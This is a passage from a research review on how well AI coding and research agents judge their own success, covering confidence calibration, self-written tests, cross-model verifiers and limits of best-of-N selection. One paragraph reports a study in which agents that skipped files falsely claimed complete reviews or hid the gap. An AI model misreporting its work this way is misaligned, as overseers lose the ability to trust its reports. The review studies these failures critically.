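Estimates made during the run were no better at predicting success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). A search that dropped branches as Claude's confidence fell would probably have lost at least as large a share of good branches as of bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period.

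Asking reviewers to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%. For GPT, however, the instruction only made the reviewer more pessimistic, lowering estimates by 11 points for successful attempts and 12 for failed ones. Rescaling the ordinary estimates gave a much lower calibration error, 0.01. Estimates fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures with Claude, and by 5 and 18 with Gemini. Larger drops for failures would help rank successful attempts above failed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

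The small sample makes all the ranking results imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking could be anything from slightly worse than guessing to moderately useful.

The reviewers also couldn't run code, a restriction meant to keep them from seeing test results. The experiment therefore measures what a model can tell by reading, whereas a coding agent in normal use can usually test its patch.

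An agent that can run code may not use it to check its work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The agents could write and run programs, but on average they predicted higher scores than they achieved. Telling them to verify their answers, and not to submit without convincing evidence, barely changed what they did. The share that checked against reference data rose from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters checked only the format.

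When Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that scored an answer against the correct solution, agents checked against a reference roughly three times as often and their calibration error fell sharply. The drop in error is unsurprising because the tool revealed the true score. The increase in checking is more informative because it suggests that agents check more when the system gives them an easy way to.

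### Inflated confidence that still ranks outcomes

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for self-assessment in *Last Step Matters*. They asked five open models, ranging from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to report their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. The tasks came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The models made eight attempts at each task.

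Confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. The confidence scores were also badly inflated. In runs of at least 11 steps, mean final confidence was 65%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Rescaling could remove the inflation without changing how the runs rank, but a fixed threshold on the raw scores is risky. Treating any final confidence below 80% as a failure was right 95% of the time but caught only 46% of the failures.

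Halfway through a run, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this to changes of direction. In 87% of the BrowseComp runs, the agent explicitly abandoned its line of search at least once, so its earlier confidence was about a lead it later dropped. Confidence became informative once the agent settled on a final direction. In correct runs, confidence at the last step was on average 15 points higher than in the first 70% of the run, while in incorrect runs it was 6 points lower.

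On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents changed direction less often, perhaps because their commands alter files, which makes it harder to start again. Their confidence also became informative earlier in an attempt. For the three models tested, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

These AUROCs pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. A restart experiment gives some evidence that confidence also distinguishes attempts at the same task. The agent started again whenever its final confidence was below 90, for up to ten attempts, and accuracy rose with each extra attempt allowed. If confidence had depended only on the task, the system would have discarded right and wrong answers to the same task equally often. However, the agent also learned on each new attempt that its previous answer was probably wrong. That hint alone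 can help on hard questions, where most first answers are wrong.

Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests the same thing, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than chance at choosing among its own patches for the same issue.

The type of task may explain much of the difference from Kaddour and colleagues' results. A research agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, and an agent at a command line sees what its commands did. The patch reviewers had to predict how code would behave without running it. If so, self-assessment is useful when the agent has already gathered evidence about the result, and much less useful when it can only read a plausible solution.

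An agent's confidence score can have a high AUROC without measuring the quality of its work. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on shopping, website and household tasks. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, multiplying its confidence scores from all steps gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing those scores with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs on ALFWorld tend to be longer, so a score that falls with each step can predict failure there.

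### Self-assessment in newer models

Models released since those experiments are still overconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests, by an average of 20 percentage points, and that their estimates had little correlation with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. On a task involving PHP's source code, Sol and Claude Opus 5 both recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

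The size of the error varies between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise found Claude Sonnet 5 better calibrated than the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

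*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight recent models as agents acting in a physical or simulated environment. Their judgements after the work were more accurate than their forecasts, unlike the rankings in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. These agents could observe the effects of their actions, which may explain the difference. But their confidence also rose, and calibration errors after the work still ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%.

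An agent's written report can be as misleading as its confidence score. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. A verifier that relies on the final report can therefore miss failures that the record of tool calls would reveal.

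### Training agents to report accurate confidence

If overconfidence comes partly from how developers train models, rewarding accurate estimates might correct it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this in October 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B. At every step, the agent reported its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the outcome Y was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), each step earned

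r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

E[r] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The expected score is highest when the reported confidence c equals the true chance of success p, so an agent does best by reporting its honest estimate. For an attempt with a 30% chance of success, reporting 0.3 gives an average score of 0.79, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.43.

In each training round, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The training signal for a step was

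A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

where Ȳ is the average outcome of the six attempts and r̄ is their average reward. The first part strengthens successful behaviour, and the second strengthens accurate confidence. The full reward also included small terms for correct formatting and for keeping the confidence scores spread out.

On ALFWorld, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while the agent's success rate stayed about the same. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its mean confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported 0.057 would have had almost no calibration error, but its confidence could not have been used to rank likely successes above likely failures.

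The ranking also improved. Training raised pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara separated comparisons between tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task, and found that the gain came from comparisons between tasks. The agent recognised earlier which tasks it would fail, even at the first step, before it had received any feedback on its actions. Within tasks, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement.

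A search needs to rank attempts at the same task. With a within-task AUROC near 0.6, choosing whichever of two patches for the Django bug the agent is more confident in would select the correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The training method helps explain the result. If all six attempts at a task fail, the signal lowers confidence in each one, which teaches the agent that the task is hard. The agent can learn what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones only on tasks that have both. Hathidara suggests that getting better at telling them apart within a task will need training signals that contrast them directly.

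The evidence against within-task learning is limited. At most 20 ALFWorld tasks in each version had both successful and failed attempts, too few to rule out a modest gain. On TextWorld, another text-based environment, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. All these agents used Qwen2.5-7B. The 14-billion-parameter version showed a small pooled gain, but newer and larger models may respond differently.

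### Predicting success from activations

A model's internal activations might contain information about success that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tested this in September 2026 with three small coding models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B). The agents had up to ten turns for each of 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL queries and 971 Python problems.

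Mammen and colleagues compared two of their probes with predictions from token probabilities. One probe takes the activations in the model's final layer at the end of each action, averages them over the run, reduces the average to 64 numbers and predicts success from those. The other uses 28 measures of how the activations change during the run. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

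| Source of the prediction | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pattern of token probabilities over the run | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Changes in activations | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Activations at each action | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

One of the two activation methods had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Calibration was again a poor guide to ranking. For DeepSeek-Coder on Bash, average token probability had a calibration error of only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

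The comparison did not include stated confidence, so these results don't show that activations predict success better than stated confidence does. Other experiments compare stated confidence with token probabilities, and their results conflict. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than every token-probability measure in all 15 combinations. In Hathidara's experiment, token probabilities predicted success better than the untrained 7B model's stated confidence, but after training, stated confidence was the better predictor. Activations may therefore have a large advantage only in small models that are poor at reporting confidence.

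The probes also had only one run per task, so they may have learned to recognise hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested activations within tasks, using ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B. Their probes of activations after one, three, five and ten turns were among the early monitors whose AUROC stayed between about 0.50 and 0.55. The Laguna experiment was large enough to reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.554, so it would have revealed a strong early signal if this type of probe could read one. These results weaken the case for using such probes to abort runs and save tokens, but activations from a finished run may still help choose among attempts.

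Probes may also share some of the model's blind spots. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of reasoning would reach the right answer. The probe was well calibrated on new problems, but it was more likely to miss failures caused by gaps in the model's capability than near misses. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem may also lack the information needed to recognise its mistake.

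### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its own mistakes when it checks its work, a different model should catch more of them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

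They measured the benefit of a verifier by the improvement from drawing new answers until it accepts one. With enough draws, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which gives

gain = precision − solver accuracy

If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are correct, the predicted gain in accuracy is the difference, 25 percentage points. In trials with up to ten draws, this formula predicted the measured improvements well.

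Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training the Qwen models for reasoning similarly made them better at verifying other families' answers, but increased their false positives on their own answers and reduced their gains from self-verification.

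One possible cause is shared errors, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake. Another is self-preference, where a model favours its own style of writing or reasoning whether or not the answer is right. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families. A preference only for its own output can't explain the result across families. But similar solutions can share style as well as substance, so the result doesn't separate shared errors from a preference for familiar reasoning.

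Strong reasoning models may also gain less from reviewing a finished answer because they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This earlier checking could also explain the false positives. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, its remaining wrong answers mostly contain errors it can't, so it would accept many of them even without any preference for its own work.

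Kaddour and colleagues tested agents for self-preference by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches, as well as their own, on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT also had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks, so patch quality, rather than self-preference, could explain at least part of why GPT rated its own patches higher. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

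Using a verifier from another model family doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Before starting work, all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Lu and colleagues' evidence for cross-family checking comes from single questions, where a verifier needs only the problem and the answer. In agent tasks, access to the workspace may matter more than which model does the checking.

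### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would have one model make about ten attempts at each of several hundred tasks, then compare different judges on the same attempts. The recordings that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used are already large enough. About 200 of the 500 tasks had both successes and failures for Laguna-XS.2, and 174 did for Qwen3.6-35B. Researchers could use those tasks to compare:

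- the model's stated confidence at the end of its own run
- a fresh instance of the same model that can only read the work
- a fresh instance that can also run code
- a probe trained on activations from the finished run
- a model from another family, with and without the ability to run code

The main measures would be within-task AUROC and the success rate when each judge picks one of the ten attempts. Hidden tests would determine which attempts succeeded, and every judge would have the same compute budget. If running code improved judgments a lot and model families differed little, that would suggest that models misjudge their own attempts mainly because they lack evidence. If a judge from another family did better with the same evidence, the more likely problem would be the model's reliance on its own reasoning.

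To separate shared errors from self-preference, a third model could rewrite each patch and its explanation in a different style without changing the program's behaviour. This should reduce false positives caused by style but not those caused by shared errors. The comparison would also need to include current frontier models, because self-assessment results from small open models may not apply to the strongest agents. It would have to omit the activation probe for models whose weights aren't released.

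## Are tests written by the model an independent check?

Tests that a model writes are only partly independent of it. Running them shows what the program does, but the expected answers come from the model's reading of the task.

Suppose a booking system needs a function that counts the days of a stay, including the days of arrival and departure. For a stay from the 3rd to the 5th, the correct answer is 3. A model that overlooks the word "including" writes a program that subtracts one date from the other and returns 2, then writes a test that expects 2. The wrong program passes this test, and a correct one would fail it. Running tests can still reveal other faults, such as a crash on a stay that runs into the next month, because the agent would see the crash whatever answer the test expected.

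A model is more likely to repeat a mistake in its tests if it writes them after the code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests generated after faulty code often replicated its faults. These tests had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that read a buggy program, treated the faulty behaviour as intended and wrote a test requiring it. When models generated tests from buggy code, the share of the code that the tests executed, which is the usual measure of a test suite's thoroughness, was only weakly correlated with bug detection.

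Having a different model write the tests should help, but different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The correlation is stronger between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

### Choosing by agreement

One response is to generate many programs and tests and look for agreement between them. CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest score. Silva and Perera (2026) explain in *BACE* that this approach assumes wrong programs and wrong tests rarely agree, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

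That is plausible for random slips, but not for a misreading that the wording of the task invites. In the following invented example, a model writes ten programs and five tests for the booking task, and three of the tests leave out a day. Two other selection rules are included for comparison. MBR-Exec scores a program by the share of programs that behave the same way, and MaxPass scores it by the share of tests it passes. The CodeT column gives the product of these two scores.

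| Programs | Number | Tests passed | MBR-Exec | MaxPass | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Leave out a day | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Other error | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules choose a program that leaves out a day.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, explain what these rules have in common. Each estimates the probability that a program c is correct, using samples from the model. MBR-Exec estimates the chance that another sampled program c′ behaves like c, and MaxPass the chance that c passes a sampled test suite t. Menet and colleagues call a model code-test calibrated if the two are equal for every program:

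P(c′ behaves like c) = P(c passes t)

With such a model, both rules should choose equally well. In experiments with three open models, MaxPass consistently did better, so the models were not calibrated in this sense.

Given enough samples, these rules find the program that is most likely to be correct according to the model's beliefs. If those beliefs reflect what the user wanted, it is also the program most likely to actually be correct. In the booking example they don't, so more samples would only make the estimates for the wrong program more precise.

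The theory does help with random error. A strict rule requires a program to pass a whole test suite, or two programs to agree on every test, while a soft rule gives partial credit. Menet and colleagues prove that with m test suites, the soft estimate of how similarly two programs behave has a signal-to-noise ratio at least m² times higher than the strict one. On a set of quantum-programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 42.0% of the time with random selection among ten programs, 48.5% with the strict form of MaxPass, and 54.1% with the soft form.

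### How much the task description limits the gain

Menet and colleagues also studied agents that use test results to revise their programs. They model success after T rounds as approximately

success(T) ≈ S − Δ − k / √T

where S is the best achievable success rate, k is a constant, and Δ is the loss from ambiguity in the task description. Running more tests teaches the agent how its code and libraries behave, which shrinks the last term. It can't shrink Δ, because no execution result reveals what the user meant.

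Δ was estimated by comparing ten rounds of feedback from the model's own tests with ten rounds from the tests that decide success. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-235B.

| Tasks | First round | Ten rounds, own tests | Ten rounds, grading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 33.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Quantum programming | 53.0% | 56.2% | 72.3% |
| LeetCode puzzles | 24.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

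The model's own tests helped as much as the grading tests on LeetCode but didn't help on BigCodeBenchHard. LeetCode descriptions typically include example inputs and outputs, while the other benchmarks' descriptions don't. When Menet and colleagues added descriptions of the grading tests, with examples, to the quantum tasks, the gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. The additions also revealed part of what the grader would check, so the improvement isn't due only to clearer task descriptions.

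Ambiguity can't explain the whole gap between a model's own tests and the grading tests. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests, even on LeetCode, where the descriptions were just as clear. Menet and colleagues attribute this to these models writing poor tests, so their estimate of Δ reflects both unclear tasks and weak test-writing. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was only 5.3 points for MiniMax-M2.7, which suggests that real bug reports, together with the repository, often contain enough information.

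### Weighting tests by how well they agree

The pass rate on self-written tests is informative despite these weaknesses. In *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote one program and ten tests for each problem. The share of tests passed predicted success on hidden tests with an AUROC of 0.822 on HumanEval and 0.730 on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Because there was only one program per problem, these scores could partly reflect which problems were easy.

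Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, tried to find the informative tests without knowing which programs are correct. They hold out one test, rank the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass, and check whether programs that pass the held-out test rank higher. The result is a leave-one-out AUROC, L, for each test. If test outcomes are independent once a program's correctness is known, its expected value for test j satisfies

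E[Lⱼ] − ½ = [π(1 − π) / (pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))] · (Aⱼ − ½) · δⱼ

where π is the share of correct programs and pⱼ is the share of all programs that pass the test. Aⱼ is the AUROC with which the remaining tests rank correct programs above wrong ones. The test's discriminative power δⱼ is its pass rate among correct programs minus its pass rate among wrong ones. A test that every program passes is useless for ranking even if it is valid, while a flawed test can help if correct programs pass it more often.

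The simpler version of ACES then gives each test the weight

wⱼ = max(0, Lⱼ − ½) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

A second version starts from equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly to increase agreement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. HumanEval+ uses stricter grading tests.

| Selection method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
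|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| ACES, weights computed once | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES, weights adjusted repeatedly | 84.2% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

Weighting matters more when the tests are poor. On harder LeetCode problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B succeeded on 20.7% of single attempts. Choosing the program that passed the most self-written tests lowered this to 17.1%. Computing the weights once raised the success rate to 25.0%, but adjusting them repeatedly gave only 19.7%.

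The formula also implies that the method fails when most tests share a misreading. Those tests rank wrong programs above correct ones, so Aⱼ falls below ½, the sign reverses, and a misleading test looks informative. In the booking example, the two correct tests have a leave-one-out AUROC of 0.14 and get no weight, while the three misread tests have one of 0.63 and determine the choice. The independence assumption also fails here, because one misreading affects several tests.

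Sun, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires the average test to be clearly helpful. They found that this condition held for 83% of the HumanEval problems that had both correct and wrong programs, and for 71% of such problems in MBPP. On the 52 MBPP problems where the average test was unhelpful or worse, repeated adjustment chose a correct program 16 times, and the simpler version did so 9 times.

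ACES is also better at keeping useful tests than at removing misleading ones. Its simpler version gave positive weight to at least 94.8% of informative tests. But 26.3% of the MBPP tests were misleading, and about two thirds of those (17.3% of all MBPP tests) still received positive weight. Most of these tests had little power in either direction, which limits the harm.

### Updating beliefs about both

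Silva and Perera's system, BACE, treats each test result as uncertain evidence about both the program and the test. It keeps a population of each, along with the probability that each member is correct. In alternate generations, a language model revises the programs or writes new tests. When a program passes or fails a generated test, BACE adds one of these amounts to the program's log-odds of being correct:

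pass: ln[ (b + α(1 − b)) / (βb + γ(1 − b)) ]

fail: ln[ (1 − α)(1 − b) / ((1 − β)b + (1 − γ)(1 − b)) ]

Here b is the current probability that the test is valid. The other terms are assumed error rates: α is the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, β that a wrong program passes a valid test, and γ that a wrong program passes an invalid test. Silva and Perera set them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. A similar rule updates the probability that each test is valid.

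New tests start at b = 0.2. Passing one multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.17, and failing one multiplies them by 0.95. For a test with b = 0.9, the factors are 4.4 and 0.11. These figures exclude the damping factor that BACE applies to each update. A wrong test therefore has little effect until credible programs have supported it.

BACE relies on the one to three worked examples in the problem statement to stop programs and tests from confirming one another's mistakes. It treats these examples as certainly valid and rules out any program that fails one. If the booking task stated that a same-day stay counts as one day, the programs that leave out a day would return 0 and fail. If the examples don't expose a misreading, the formula gives little protection. It treats each test as separate evidence and assumes that wrong programs pass invalid tests only a quarter of the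 time, but programs and tests that share a misreading would agree almost every time.

Silva and Perera compared BACE with earlier systems on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, averaging three runs. AgentCoder generates tests, treats them as correct and revises programs until they pass. CodeSIM reasons through the given examples instead.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 57.5% | 45.0% |
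| AgentCoder | 52.1% | 57.5% |
| CodeSIM | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| BACE | 72.5% | 66.7% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, AgentCoder did worse than generating a program once. Success fell from 96.3% to 79.6% on easy problems and from 76.0% to 69.3% on medium ones, but barely changed on hard ones. The loss came on problems the model could usually solve already, which fits Silva and Perera's explanation that faulty tests made the system "repair" correct programs. However, the overall drop of 5.4 points is about the size of AgentCoder's variation between runs, and with GPT-5-Mini the same method gained 12.5 points.

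Most of BACE's gain doesn't depend on generated tests. On the 37 hard problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 26.1% directly and 41.4% when BACE evolved the programs using only the given examples. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and evolving the tests as well raised it to 49.6%. The last two gains amount to one and two problems, so their size is uncertain.

### Filtering tests with outside evidence

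For bug repair, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) has the model write tests from the issue description and keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A test that passes on that code hasn't reproduced the bug, which is a common weakness of the generated tests in R2E-Gym. But a test can fail on the unrepaired code and still expect the wrong answer. If the original booking function returned 1 for the stay from the 3rd to the 5th, a test wrongly expecting 2 would fail and be kept.

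Sengupta also keeps the hidden tests out of the search and uses them only to measure the final result. A developer with a new bug wouldn't have these tests. On 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. These are single runs, and they don't isolate the effect of the admission rule.

Known correct solutions make a much stronger filter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten input generators for each programming-contest problem and drew 15 candidate tests from each generator. They kept a test only if human solutions agreed on the output. The model chose the inputs, but human-written programs supplied the expected outputs, so the model's misreading of a problem could not affect those outputs. Some failures were still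 ambiguous, because the test could be invalid, the solution mislabelled or the problem unsuitable. This approach suits benchmarks and training data, but a new bug doesn't come with a set of correct solutions.

When an edit is supposed to preserve behaviour, the existing program can serve as the reference for testing it. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to make 470 edits to the code of a software agent. The repository's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the edits that were meant to change behaviour and none of the harmless ones. A suite generated from the original code rejected 59.9% of the edits meant to change behaviour and 4.0% of the harmless ones. Their method, TeSearch, favours small suites that detect artificial faults planted in the code.

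This result shows that tests written by people can be independent of the model and still miss most of what matters, and that generated tests can do better when existing code determines the expected answers. A bug fix has to change some behaviour, so tests generated this way can check that the rest still works but can't confirm the fix.

### Predicting what a test would return

*SWE-World* used a separately trained model to predict test results, but the model that wrote the program can also predict them. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through a program step by step and predict its output. The same model wrote several solutions to a contest problem, predicted their outputs on the problem's public tests, and submitted the solution predicted to pass the most tests.

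Here the expected answers are independent of the model because they come from the problem statement, but the program's behaviour is now the model's guess. If the model also wrote the expected answers, no part of the check would be independent of the model. Maimon and colleagues reduce one source of bias by giving the model only the code and the input when it predicts the output, so it can't adjust its prediction to match the expected answer.

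After training, a model based on CWM, an open coding model, correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on one benchmark and 86.5% on another. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 68.4% and 76.5%. Using these predictions to select solutions raised success by up to 5.5 points, somewhat less than running the tests would have. Prediction is therefore a weaker substitute for execution on short contest programs that are easy to run. It is more useful when execution is slow or the environment is hard to build.

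### Separating weak inputs from wrong expectations

A generated test can miss a wrong program because its input never triggers the fault or because its expected answer repeats the mistake. Most of the success rates above combine these causes. To separate them, researchers could have a model make many attempts at several hundred tasks that have a correct reference program, and have the same model write the tests. They could then replace only each test's expected answer with the reference program's output. The fall in the false positive rate would measure the harm from wrong expected answers, and any remaining false positives would come from weak inputs.

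Repeating this with tests written before the code, tests written after it, and tests written by another developer's model would show how much independence each arrangement adds. The most direct measure would be how often a wrong program's output exactly matches a wrong test's expected answer. If these matches were much more common when one model wrote both the program and the test, a different test author would help. If they were about as common when different models wrote them, the task description would more likely be the cause, and a few worked examples from the user would probably help more than hundreds of extra tests.

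## How verifier errors limit the gain from more attempts

A verifier that accepts some wrong candidates limits what best-of-N can achieve, whether the errors come from weak test inputs, wrong expected answers or a lenient judge. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (October 2026) gives an exact formula for that limit and for how quickly a search reaches it.

### The success formula

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts correct attempts at its true positive rate τ and wrong ones at its false positive rate f. The search makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the search submits nothing and fails.

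The chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it is

a = τp

and the chance that the verifier accepts it, correct or not, is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The verifier accepts at least one of N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

success(N) = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but they don't change how often an accepted attempt is correct. The table shows an agent with p = 0.3 and two verifiers with τ = 0.9.

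| Attempts | Coverage | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 39% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 39% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 39% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 39% |

With one attempt, the search does slightly worse with either verifier than with none, because each verifier rejects a tenth of correct attempts and the search has nothing else to submit. After 16 attempts, the agent has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the search still fails a fifth of the time with the better verifier and three fifths of the time with the worse one.

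The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. Among accepted attempts, the odds of being correct are

a / (s − a) = [p / (1 − p)] · (τ / f)

so the verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio τ/f. A strict verifier that rejects half of the correct attempts can still have a high ceiling if it accepts very few wrong ones, and more sampling makes up for the rejections. No amount of sampling makes up for false positives. Difficulty matters too. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 79% on a task the agent solves 30% of the time, but 32% on one it solves 5% of the time.

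The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so it can be wrong when the agent keeps producing nearly identical answers, especially for large N. It also has to be applied to each task separately and then averaged, because tasks differ so much in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

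*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how verifier errors affect success. A model of about a billion parameters answered GSM8K problems correctly 20.9% of the time. It generated 32 answers to each problem, and a verifier selected one. A perfect verifier raised success to 77.2%, which equals coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32. Flipping a random 10% of its verdicts lowered success to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. A verifier that checked only the answer's format did no better than random selection.

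With 10% of verdicts flipped, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the formula would predict about 70% from the average solve rate. Uneven difficulty probably explains why the measured figure was so much lower. Problems that the model rarely solves have low ceilings, and higher ceilings on easy problems don't make up for them.

Majority voting, which needs no verifier, reached 45.5% in the same experiment. It beat the verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped but not the one with 10% flipped. Voting has a separate limit, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). With enough samples, the vote picks the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it, so accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows.

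### Submitting the highest score

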